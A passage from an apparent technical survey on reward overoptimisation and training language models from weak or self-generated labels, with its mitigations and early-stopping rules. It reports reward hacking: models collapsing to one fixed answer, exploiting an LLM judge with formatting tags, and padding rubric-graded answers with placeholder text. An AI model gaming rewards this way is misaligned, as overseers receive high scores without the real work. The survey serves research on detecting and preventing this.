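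*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) gives conditions under which self-training leads to high accuracy on true labels. They resemble those that Lang and colleagues later used for weak supervisors. Two inputs are neighbours if a small change, such as a slightly different crop of an image, can turn one into the other or bring the two together. The conditions concern how neighbours connect the inputs within each class:

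- The classes are well separated, so neighbours almost always have the same true label.
- Each class has the expansion property. If a set of its inputs is not too large, the set together with all its neighbours is at least c times as large, for some c greater than 1.
- Training includes a regularizer that makes the student give neighbours the same answer.
- There is enough unlabelled data.

An idealised case shows how these conditions remove errors. Suppose the student always gives neighbours the same answer, neighbours always belong to the same class, and expansion holds for any set of up to half a class. If the student gets some inputs of a class wrong, it must get all their neighbours wrong too, so adding the neighbours doesn't make the set of errors any larger. Expansion rules this out for any set of up to half the class, so the student must get either none of the class wrong or more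 than half.

Now suppose that 20% of the pseudo-labels in this class are wrong. A student that gets the whole class right disagrees with 20% of the pseudo-labels, while one that gets more than half of the class wrong disagrees with at least 30%, because its mistakes can match the wrong labels on at most 20% of the examples. Training to match the pseudo-labels therefore favours the correct student. In this simplified argument, the same holds whenever fewer than a quarter of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong.

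The argument fails if the mistakes form a group with no neighbours outside it, because the student can then be wrong on that group and still be consistent everywhere. The theorem of Li and colleagues fails for the same kind of error, where every label in one cluster is wrong. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) also describes a guarantee for linear classifiers that requires a suitable initial model.

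### Language models trained on their own majority answers

A language model can produce pseudo-labels by voting among its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 solutions to each maths problem and used the most common final answer as the label. A solution got a reward of 1 if it reached that answer and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning then made the rewarded solutions more likely. The labels came from a new vote by the current model at every training step.

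They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on 17,398 competition problems from the DAPO dataset. Accuracy on three other sets of problems at first rose about as fast as it did with true labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the original model's accuracy and 75% of what training with true labels eventually reached, and then collapsed. Each step used 16 problems, so at the peak the model had seen only about 40–55% of the dataset, each problem once, and the collapse can't have come from memorising repeated examples. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, accuracy collapsed only after more than two epochs.

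The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell. If a model gives the same answer to every problem, its answers always match each other and it gets the highest possible reward. The trained model came close to doing this. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an example with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which answered "1" to nearly every problem by the end of training. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

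Studies disagree about how much the collapse damages beyond the final answer. Shafayat and colleagues found that the text before the final answer had become almost random. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the reasoning stayed largely intact and the model did about as well as before on other tasks, so it may mainly have learned to put a fixed answer at the end.

Early stopping prevented most of the loss. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set, and Shafayat and colleagues could find a good stopping point with true labels for just 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 174. They also tried three ways of making the exact stopping point matter less:

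- They took all the labels from the original model's votes and never updated them. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was similar to the peak with changing labels.
- They kept only the third of the problems on which the original model agreed with itself most often. Three epochs on these take about as many steps as one epoch on the full set, but accuracy did not collapse.
- They trained on a small test set of 30 problems. The model soon gave one consistent answer to each problem, after which all its solutions got the same reward and there was nothing left to reinforce.

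The second method is a form of confidence filtering and needs no true labels. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly gives no positive reward when the vote is too close. This is especially useful with a common training method, GRPO, which divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation. If a share f of the solutions agree with the majority, each of them gets a weight of

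√((1 − f)/f)

A majority of 80% gives a weight of 0.5, while a leading answer with only 10% of the votes gives a weight of 3. Without a filter, a weak and probably unreliable vote can strongly affect the solutions that match it.

More votes do not always help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates chance errors, which come from sampling a limited number of answers, from cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common on harder problems, which may be why the harder dataset led to an earlier collapse.

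### Why wrong majorities often do little harm at first

If a model learned each problem separately, training on majority answers would only make its most common answer more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of this answer then approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. The model could become at most as accurate as its original majority vote. However, in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that a model trained on some problems corrected its majority answer on about 20% of the difficult new problems it had previously got wrong, about three times as many as expected by chance.

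They explain this by noting that all problems in a batch change the same weights. In a typical batch, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so wrong labels matter mainly if they push the weights in a common direction. If each reward is flipped independently with probability ε, the average update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. With 20% flipped, the average update is 40% smaller but has the same direction.

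To test this, they compared updates from several kinds of reward with the update from true labels, using the same solutions each time. A similarity of 1 means that the two average updates point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Similarity to the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
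| True labels with flips based on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels with flips based on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Flips based on length are a systematic error, like the wrong labels on long texts in Burns and colleagues' experiments. These flips did far more damage than random flips at the same error rate, and at a 31% error rate they pushed the model away from the truth. The majority vote's errors behaved like random flips.

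Matching the direction of each update did not produce equally good models. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority-vote accuracy on a standard maths test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Small errors also added up over successive steps slightly faster than independent errors would. These runs covered about 5,000 problems, fewer than Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen at its peak, so they are better evidence about the period of improvement than about the collapse.

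Wilson and colleagues also found that labels from the original model provided much less of the correct update than labels from the current one, even though they were nearly as accurate. Shafayat and colleagues nonetheless got good results from fixed labels. The two findings may be compatible, because a weaker update in the right direction could still reach a similar accuracy over a longer run, but neither study tested this.

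*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy, and much less on the training settings.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found lasting gains from majority voting only in models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved for a while on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps. A Llama model did much better with majority labels if it had first trained on more mathematical text and on worked solutions that showed their reasoning. In a separate test, they replaced some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer.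 Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, while Llama models got worse at 50% and fitted wrong labels almost as quickly as correct ones.

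## Reward models: how far to optimise against an imperfect score

The models that learned from their own majority answers earned higher and higher rewards while their accuracy collapsed. Something similar can happen when the reward comes from a reward model, which has learned people's preferences from comparisons. Developers use reward models for tasks where no simple check separates good answers from bad ones.

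A student that learns from a fixed set of labels can absorb only the mistakes in that set. A reward model scores the student's own responses, so optimisation steers the student towards whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose it mistakenly gives its highest score to a strange kind of response that the student writes once in 10,000 attempts. A random sample of 1,000 responses has about a 10% chance of containing one. If a developer generates 10,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, they will keep a response of this kind about 63% of the time.

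The student learns to raise the proxy reward, which is an imperfect score, and researchers check the result with a better score called the gold reward. Random error in the proxy makes optimisation less effective but not harmful. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with the same variance, then a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point above average on gold. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this argument to show that a falling gold reward needs another cause. They mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

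Gao and colleagues measure how far optimisation has gone by the KL divergence between the student and its starting model:

KL = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained student writes response y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, and the average runs over the trained student's responses. If the student writes half of its former responses twice as often and never writes the rest, the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

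### How the gold reward rises and falls

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimised students from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, and its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

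With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on gold. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model is itself a reward model and can make mistakes, as when it scored the pothole above the sponge. Scores on a single prompt follow the average trend only loosely.

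If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves describe the average gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the early gain, and β determines the later loss. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

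The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β)

and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which puts the peak at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

with a gain of βd. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples.

| Number of samples n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
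|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

The number of samples, n, matters little here because d grows extremely slowly with n. A developer would get 94% of the possible gain with 100 samples and 93% with 60,000.

Stopping at the wrong time loses more of the gain in reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. By the formula, a student that stops after half the ideal number of steps still gets 85% of the best gain. One that trains for twice the ideal number keeps 61%, and one that trains for 2.7 times the ideal number keeps none. In the random-feature networks of Oliveira and Paquette, by contrast, stopping too early was worse than training too long.

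The peak for reinforcement learning is also hard to predict, because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 for reinforcement learning, but only from 1.6 nats to 2.8 for best-of-n. The two methods have different constants, so these figures can't be used to compare them. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n but reached a higher peak for a given proxy score. A developer needs gold scores to fit α and β.

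### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so students could train against them for longer before the gold reward fell. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. These reward models all learned from the gold model's own preferences, so one trained on a weaker model's labels, like those of Burns and colleagues, would probably have further errors for a student to exploit.

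The student's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter student gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the difference between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. This is weak evidence that larger students are no more prone to exploiting a reward model, since it comes from only two sizes.

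Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so in their model a student can do no better than to pick the best of these. If gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

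gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the student may use and p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, a larger K cannot help unless M grows as well.

They tested how the peak gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and values of M from 600 to 300,000. The peak was close to linear in √(log M), though log M fitted nearly as well. This growth is slow, since √(log M) rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL limit should grow with log M. A developer can use this to adjust a limit that already works, but not to set the first one, because p is unknown in practice.

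### Whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the student close to its starting model:

reward − ρ log(π(y)/π₀(y))

If training converges, the student's probability for each response is proportional to π₀(y) exp(reward/ρ). With ρ = 0.2, one extra point of reward makes a response about 148 times as likely relative to the others. Further training doesn't change these probabilities, whereas without a penalty the student would keep concentrating on the highest-scoring responses.

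Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths with a student and reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty made a run settle at a point that an unpenalised run would have passed through, so it acted much like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

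The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation even at the same KL divergence, though training may take more steps to get there. The most direct later test is *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), in which students summarised Reddit posts and a larger reward model served as the gold standard. Some runs periodically reset the reference model in the penalty to the current student. In theory, i rounds with a penalty of strength ρ lead to the same final student as a single fixed penalty of strength ρ/i. In practice, a 1-billion-parameter student with resets reached a higher gold reward than any fixed penalty achieved at a similar KL divergence. Its win rate against reference summaries was 78.1%, compared with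 62.2% for a tuned fixed penalty. The gold reward therefore depended on how the student had trained as well as on its KL divergence. One of the four students, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, did equally well without resets.

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because long training between them leads the student to flatter regions, where small changes to its weights hardly change the reward. In their runs, the reward model was also more accurate on the student's responses in these regions. They then encouraged flatness directly by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the reward's gradient. The table shows percentages for students of different sizes.

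| Task and measure | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3B, win rate | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| School maths with exact checking, 0.5B, accuracy | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| School maths with a model as judge, 0.5B, accuracy | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| School maths with a model as judge, 1.5B, accuracy | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

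The runs in the first row also used early stopping, based on the win rate during training. Adding a KL penalty still improved them by almost nine points, which suggests that it does more than imitate early stopping. This comparison has only one run per method, after a search for the best penalty strength. In the maths results, the penalty lowered the smaller student's score by eight points when answers were checked exactly, but it prevented a collapse in the larger student when another language model was the judge. The judge had access to the correct answers, but students trained without the penalty still learned to exploit it with extra brackets and formatting tags. A gradient penalty offers no protection against a reward model that is wrong over a broad region.

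Distance from the starting model is also an imperfect guide to where a reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that KL penalties kept the gold reward rising only near the starting model. The gold reward did not decline at much larger distances when another method kept the student to the kinds of response that the reward model scores reliably. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that a penalised student still maximises the same faulty score, only within a smaller region.

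That region can be small and still contain disastrous responses. Suppose the starting model gives a response with probability one in a billion and the student gives it 1% of the time. The student's KL divergence from the starting model can be only 0.15 nats, but if the reward model overrates the response by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are common enough, a student can get an arbitrarily high penalised reward while being no more useful than its starting model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty makes the student with the highest penalised reward more useful. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

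### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the student on the comparisons themselves. If w is the preferred response and l the other one, the loss is

L = −log σ(ρ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ρ log(π(l)/π₀(l)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A smaller ρ lets the student move further from its starting model. Nothing scores the student's new responses during training, so it cannot search for a reward model's errors.

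The student can still get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, each with seven values of ρ, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With small values of ρ, most of the largest students reached their best win rate after a quarter of one epoch, then declined. These students had seen no comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline. Burns and colleagues saw the same early peak when they trained reward models on weak labels.

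Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n curve, fitted them about as well. The smallest students moved furthest from their starting models, and their win rates declined almost immediately. They also relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not stop the decline. Training loss and a student's accuracy in ranking the comparisons were both poor predictors of its win rate, so a developer could not have found the peak from them.

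Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which does not fully determine the student's probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, whether each has 50% or both are close to zero and C, which nobody judged, has nearly all the probability. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability to responses outside the data in this way. A DPO student can therefore move towards unfamiliar responses even without a reward model, which can overrate such responses.

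### Rubrics as rewards

The same rise and fall appears in a newer kind of training, in which a language model judges each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the response meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 students this way on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, provided the gold standard by grading the student's answers to a separate set of questions.

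On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter student's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak by step 600. By then, the student's scientific answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit. A constant bias in either judge cannot explain why one score fell while the other rose, but judging errors that changed as the student changed could be part of the explanation.

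Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which they call rubric dropout. All 16 responses to a prompt face the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. If each criterion drops out with probability f, a response's expected advantage over the others shrinks by the same factor 1 − f for every response, and this has no effect after the scores are standardised. The variance of the advantage is

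f(1 − f) Σₖ wₖ²δₖ²

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is how much better the response does on it than the group average. Suppose one response leads by 10 points because of a single criterion and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. With f = 0.5, the first response's lead is either 10 or 0, while the second's is usually between 3 and 7. The student therefore gets a much less steady signal to exploit one criterion than to improve broadly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

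The table compares gold scores without dropout to those with about half of the criteria left out. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Student and questions | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Peak, dropout | Late, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| 8B, scientific | 67.5% | 50.4% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medical | 27.9% | 23.2% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
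| 4B, scientific | 63.2% | 41.6% | 63.4% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8% | 16.3% | 19.8% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, scientific | 50.3% | 34.4% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline in most cases but did not prevent it. In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than the late score with it, so a developer who could find the right moment to stop would gain more from stopping then than from using dropout. The reward during training could not be used to find that moment, since the 8-billion-parameter student's late average on the medical training rubrics was 98% with or without dropout. For developers who cannot afford a better judge, dropout is an easy way to reduce the harm from stopping too late.

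Leaving out 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score slightly, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

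Most of these figures come from a single run. For the 4-billion-parameter student on medical questions, two runs of independent dropout scored 26.2% and 23.1% late in training, and the second is no better than training without dropout. The largest gain from dropping similar criteria together, 2.8 points, also comes from this case, but the earlier pair of runs would have given a loss of 1.1 points. The seven-point gain on scientific questions is harder to attribute to chance.

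### Ensembles and updated reward models

Several reward models are harder to exploit than one, provided they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each response by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Even with a quarter of the training labels wrong, the gold reward did not decline under either score in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which left the student with a much lower gold reward.

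An ensemble of reward models does not help with errors that its members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that students still exploited such errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but their members still shared some errors.

A developer can also collect new comparisons as the student changes and retrain the reward model on them. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k. The gain cannot keep growing with k, because the formula fails for very short distances. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and that improvements levelled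 off after about three rounds. Starting each round from the original student was most reliable, though it limited how far the student could improve.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) avoids collecting new comparisons by giving the reward model access to the student's internal activations and updating a small part of the reward model at every step. Students trained this way had higher win rates in conversation and summarisation than students trained with a fixed reward model. But the updates assume that the response with the highest current score is better than the one with the lowest. If the reward model already overrates some kind of response, the updates can reinforce the error, much as a model trained on its own pseudo-labels becomes more confident in its mistakes.

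## Stopping rules that use no true labels

A developer without true labels can't see when a student's accuracy peaks, but they can base a stopping rule on other quantities, such as how well the student predicts held-out supervisor labels, how often its predictions change and how its gradients differ between batches. Researchers designed most of these rules for image classifiers with random label errors, and good results on random errors don't guarantee that a rule will work when a supervisor's errors are systematic.

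### Accuracy on held-out supervisor labels

The simplest rule holds out some of the supervisor's labels and stops training when the student no longer gets better at predicting them. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, tested whether this works as well as stopping with true labels. They measured the student's accuracy on held-out noisy labels after every epoch, stopped training after ten epochs without improvement, and went back to the best checkpoint.

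Suppose there are K possible answers, and the supervisor gives a wrong label with probability ε, choosing each wrong answer equally often. If the student's true accuracy is A, its accuracy on the supervisor's labels is

N = (1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A)/(K − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers those on which both give the same wrong answer. With ten classes and an error rate of 40%, the sum is about 0.044 + 0.556A. A student with a true accuracy of 90% then scores about 54%, and one with 80% scores about 49%. The better student scores higher at any error rate below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% with ten classes.

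In a test on handwritten digits with 36% random errors, the results for successive epochs lay almost exactly on the predicted line relating the score to true accuracy. Higher error rates make the line flatter. At 80%, a gain of one point in true accuracy raises the score by only 0.11 points, so a developer must hold out many more labels to find the peak, which leaves fewer for training.

Toner and Storkey proved that uniform random noise is the only kind that preserves the ranking for every task and every set of models. They expected the rule to do badly with other kinds of noise, and it did for decision trees. When 42% of the labels in each class changed to one other class, the tree that scored best on the noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best tree's.

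Neural networks did much better on the same data, and their noisy and true accuracies peaked at almost the same time. Toner and Storkey then tested the rule on ten noisy image datasets with six loss functions each. In 93% of these cases, the rule did at least as well as early stopping with true labels, or the difference was within the margin of error. The table shows true accuracy for some of the best and worst cases. The fixed budget was between 100 and 150 epochs.

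| Dataset, errors and loss | Stopping on noisy labels | Stopping on true labels | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, random errors, cross-entropy | 88.4% | 88.3% | 34.2% |
| Fashion items, random errors, cross-entropy | 83.2% | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent errors, cross-entropy | 73.3% | 73.3% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent errors, cross-entropy | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
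| Handwritten characters, input-dependent errors, squared error | 53.9% | 75.1% | 76.3% |

In the last row, the three runs' results had a standard deviation of 28 points, so the rule probably failed badly in at least one run.

Toner and Storkey can't fully explain why the rule works so well for networks when the noise is not uniform, but it seems to require that the true answer remain the most common label for every kind of input. When they raised the error rate past the point where this held, the rule immediately began to do worse than stopping on true labels. That point was 90% for random errors on the fashion images but only 33% for class-dependent errors on handwritten digits.

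### How systematic errors reverse the ranking

A supervisor with good overall accuracy can still exceed this limit for some kinds of input, as the one that mislabels the longest 30% of texts does. A student might first learn the task and later learn to reverse its answers on long texts.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on short texts | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy on long texts | 90% | 20% |
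| True accuracy | 90% | 72.5% |
| Score on the supervisor's held-out labels | 66% | 90.5% |
| Score if 30% of the labels were wrong at random | 66% | 59% |

The developer would correctly choose the earlier checkpoint if the supervisor's errors were random, but if the errors were systematic, the developer would choose the later one, which is 17.5 points less accurate. Holding out more labels would not correct this mistake and would make the developer more confident in the later checkpoint.

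The formula for N fails here because it assumes that the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the student's answers. For yes-or-no questions, a more general calculation doesn't need this assumption. Suppose further training raises agreement with the supervisor by x points on questions the supervisor got right and by y points on those it got wrong, both as shares of all questions. The score on held-out labels then changes by x + y, but true accuracy changes by x − y. In the example, x is 3.5 and y is 21, so the score rises by 24.5 points while accuracy falls by 17.5.

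Real supervisors make both random and systematic errors, so the rule can still be useful. It can end training before the student memorises the random errors, but not before it learns the systematic ones. Learning those systematic errors probably caused the 10-point shortfall in PGR that Burns and colleagues found.

### Counting changed predictions

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a stopping rule called Label Wave that needs no held-out labels. After each epoch, they count the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. They average this count over the last few epochs and save a checkpoint whenever the average reaches a new low. They stop training once the average has gone a set number of epochs without a new low, and use the last saved checkpoint.

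The rule relies on a pattern observed in training on noisy labels. At first, predictions become more stable as the network learns simple patterns. When it begins to fit wrong labels, they become less stable, even for examples with correct labels. In one experiment, more than half of the correctly labelled examples were no longer classified consistently over eight epochs. Later, the network memorises individual labels and its predictions stabilise again. The developer therefore has to look for the first minimum in the number of changed predictions, since the lowest count may come at the end of training, after the network has memorised the mistakes.

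Yuan and colleagues tested Label Wave on seven image datasets and one text dataset. Some had artificial errors in 10% to 80% of their labels, either random or dependent on the input, and others had real errors from human annotators or websites. Stopping with the rule always gave an accuracy within one percentage point of the best checkpoint's.

| Dataset and errors | Best checkpoint | Label Wave |
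|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% input-dependent | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% input-dependent | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% input-dependent | 20.6% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% human mistakes | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| Clothing photographs from websites | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| News articles | 42.6% | 42.1% |

No stopping rule can do better than the best checkpoint. In the third row, Label Wave came within half a point of that checkpoint, but the network did not do well at any stage of training.

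On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, Label Wave reached 81.6% accuracy. Stopping on held-out noisy labels reached 80.3% with 5% of the data held out and 77.4% with 30%. Some of this advantage comes from training on more data. But when Yuan and colleagues calculated both measures on the same subset of examples, Label Wave's count of changed predictions still ranked the checkpoints more accurately.

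Label Wave may find no suitable stopping point if there are few wrong labels, or if strong regularization prevents the unstable stage. Yuan and colleagues note that early stopping may not be needed in those cases. A greater risk is that the student learns its supervisor's systematic errors at the same time as the task, so its predictions might keep getting more stable while it copies the errors. Label Wave's results with input-dependent and human errors are encouraging, but those errors may be harder to learn than a simple rule about text length.

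Fine-tuning a language model also leaves less time for the rule to work. Some of the student models trained by Burns and colleagues began to lose accuracy within the first epoch, before the rule could compare two epochs. A developer could instead compare predictions on a fixed set of inputs every few hundred steps. But if the learning rate falls during training, predictions tend to become more stable whatever the student is learning, which could hide the rise in changed predictions that signals when to stop. Yuan and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in their basic set-up.

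### Comparing gradients

Another group of rules looks for signs of memorisation in the gradients. When a student is learning a general pattern, a training step on one batch of examples should also lower the loss on other batches. When it is memorising individual labels, each batch pulls the weights in a different direction. Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, measure this with gradient disparity:

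‖g₁ − g₂‖

Gradient disparity is the distance between g₁ and g₂, the gradients for two batches of training examples. Forouzesh and Thiran first rescale the losses, because gradients usually shrink during training, and then average the disparity over all pairs from five batches. One version of their rule stops training once the average has risen in any five epochs, and another stops only after it has risen five epochs in a row.

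Gradient disparity has been compared as a stopping rule with cross-validation, which trains several networks, each with a different part of the data held out. With half of the labels random, both methods reached about 97.3% accuracy on handwritten digits. With only 1,280 training images from CIFAR-100, gradient disparity reached 3.7% and cross-validation 1.6%, but both are so close to the 1% expected from guessing that the difference means little in practice. The clearest advantage of gradient disparity was that it depended less on the exact stopping threshold. Across 20 thresholds, its accuracy was similar to or higher than that of cross-validation and varied less. It also needs only one training run.

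Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, use the size of the gradient instead. A gradient calculated from M examples is only an estimate of what unlimited data would give. For weight i, let gᵢ be this estimate and vᵢ the variance of the gradient between individual examples. If the true gradient were zero, chance alone would make gᵢ² about vᵢ/M. They stop training when the average of

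M gᵢ² / vᵢ

over all the weights falls below 1. With 10,000 examples and a standard deviation of 2 between them, chance alone would produce a gradient of about 0.02. A gradient of 0.05 gives a value of 6.25, so training continues, while one of 0.01 gives 0.25, so training stops. If the developer calculates gradients from small batches, the batch size replaces M.

Mahsereci and colleagues tried the rule on simple regression problems, breast-cancer data and small neural networks. On the breast-cancer data, the loss on held-out examples fell throughout training, so it gave no stopping point, but the gradient rule did. *Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation* (2021) describes the gradient rule's results as good compared with those of held-out labels, but notes that the rule needs tuning.

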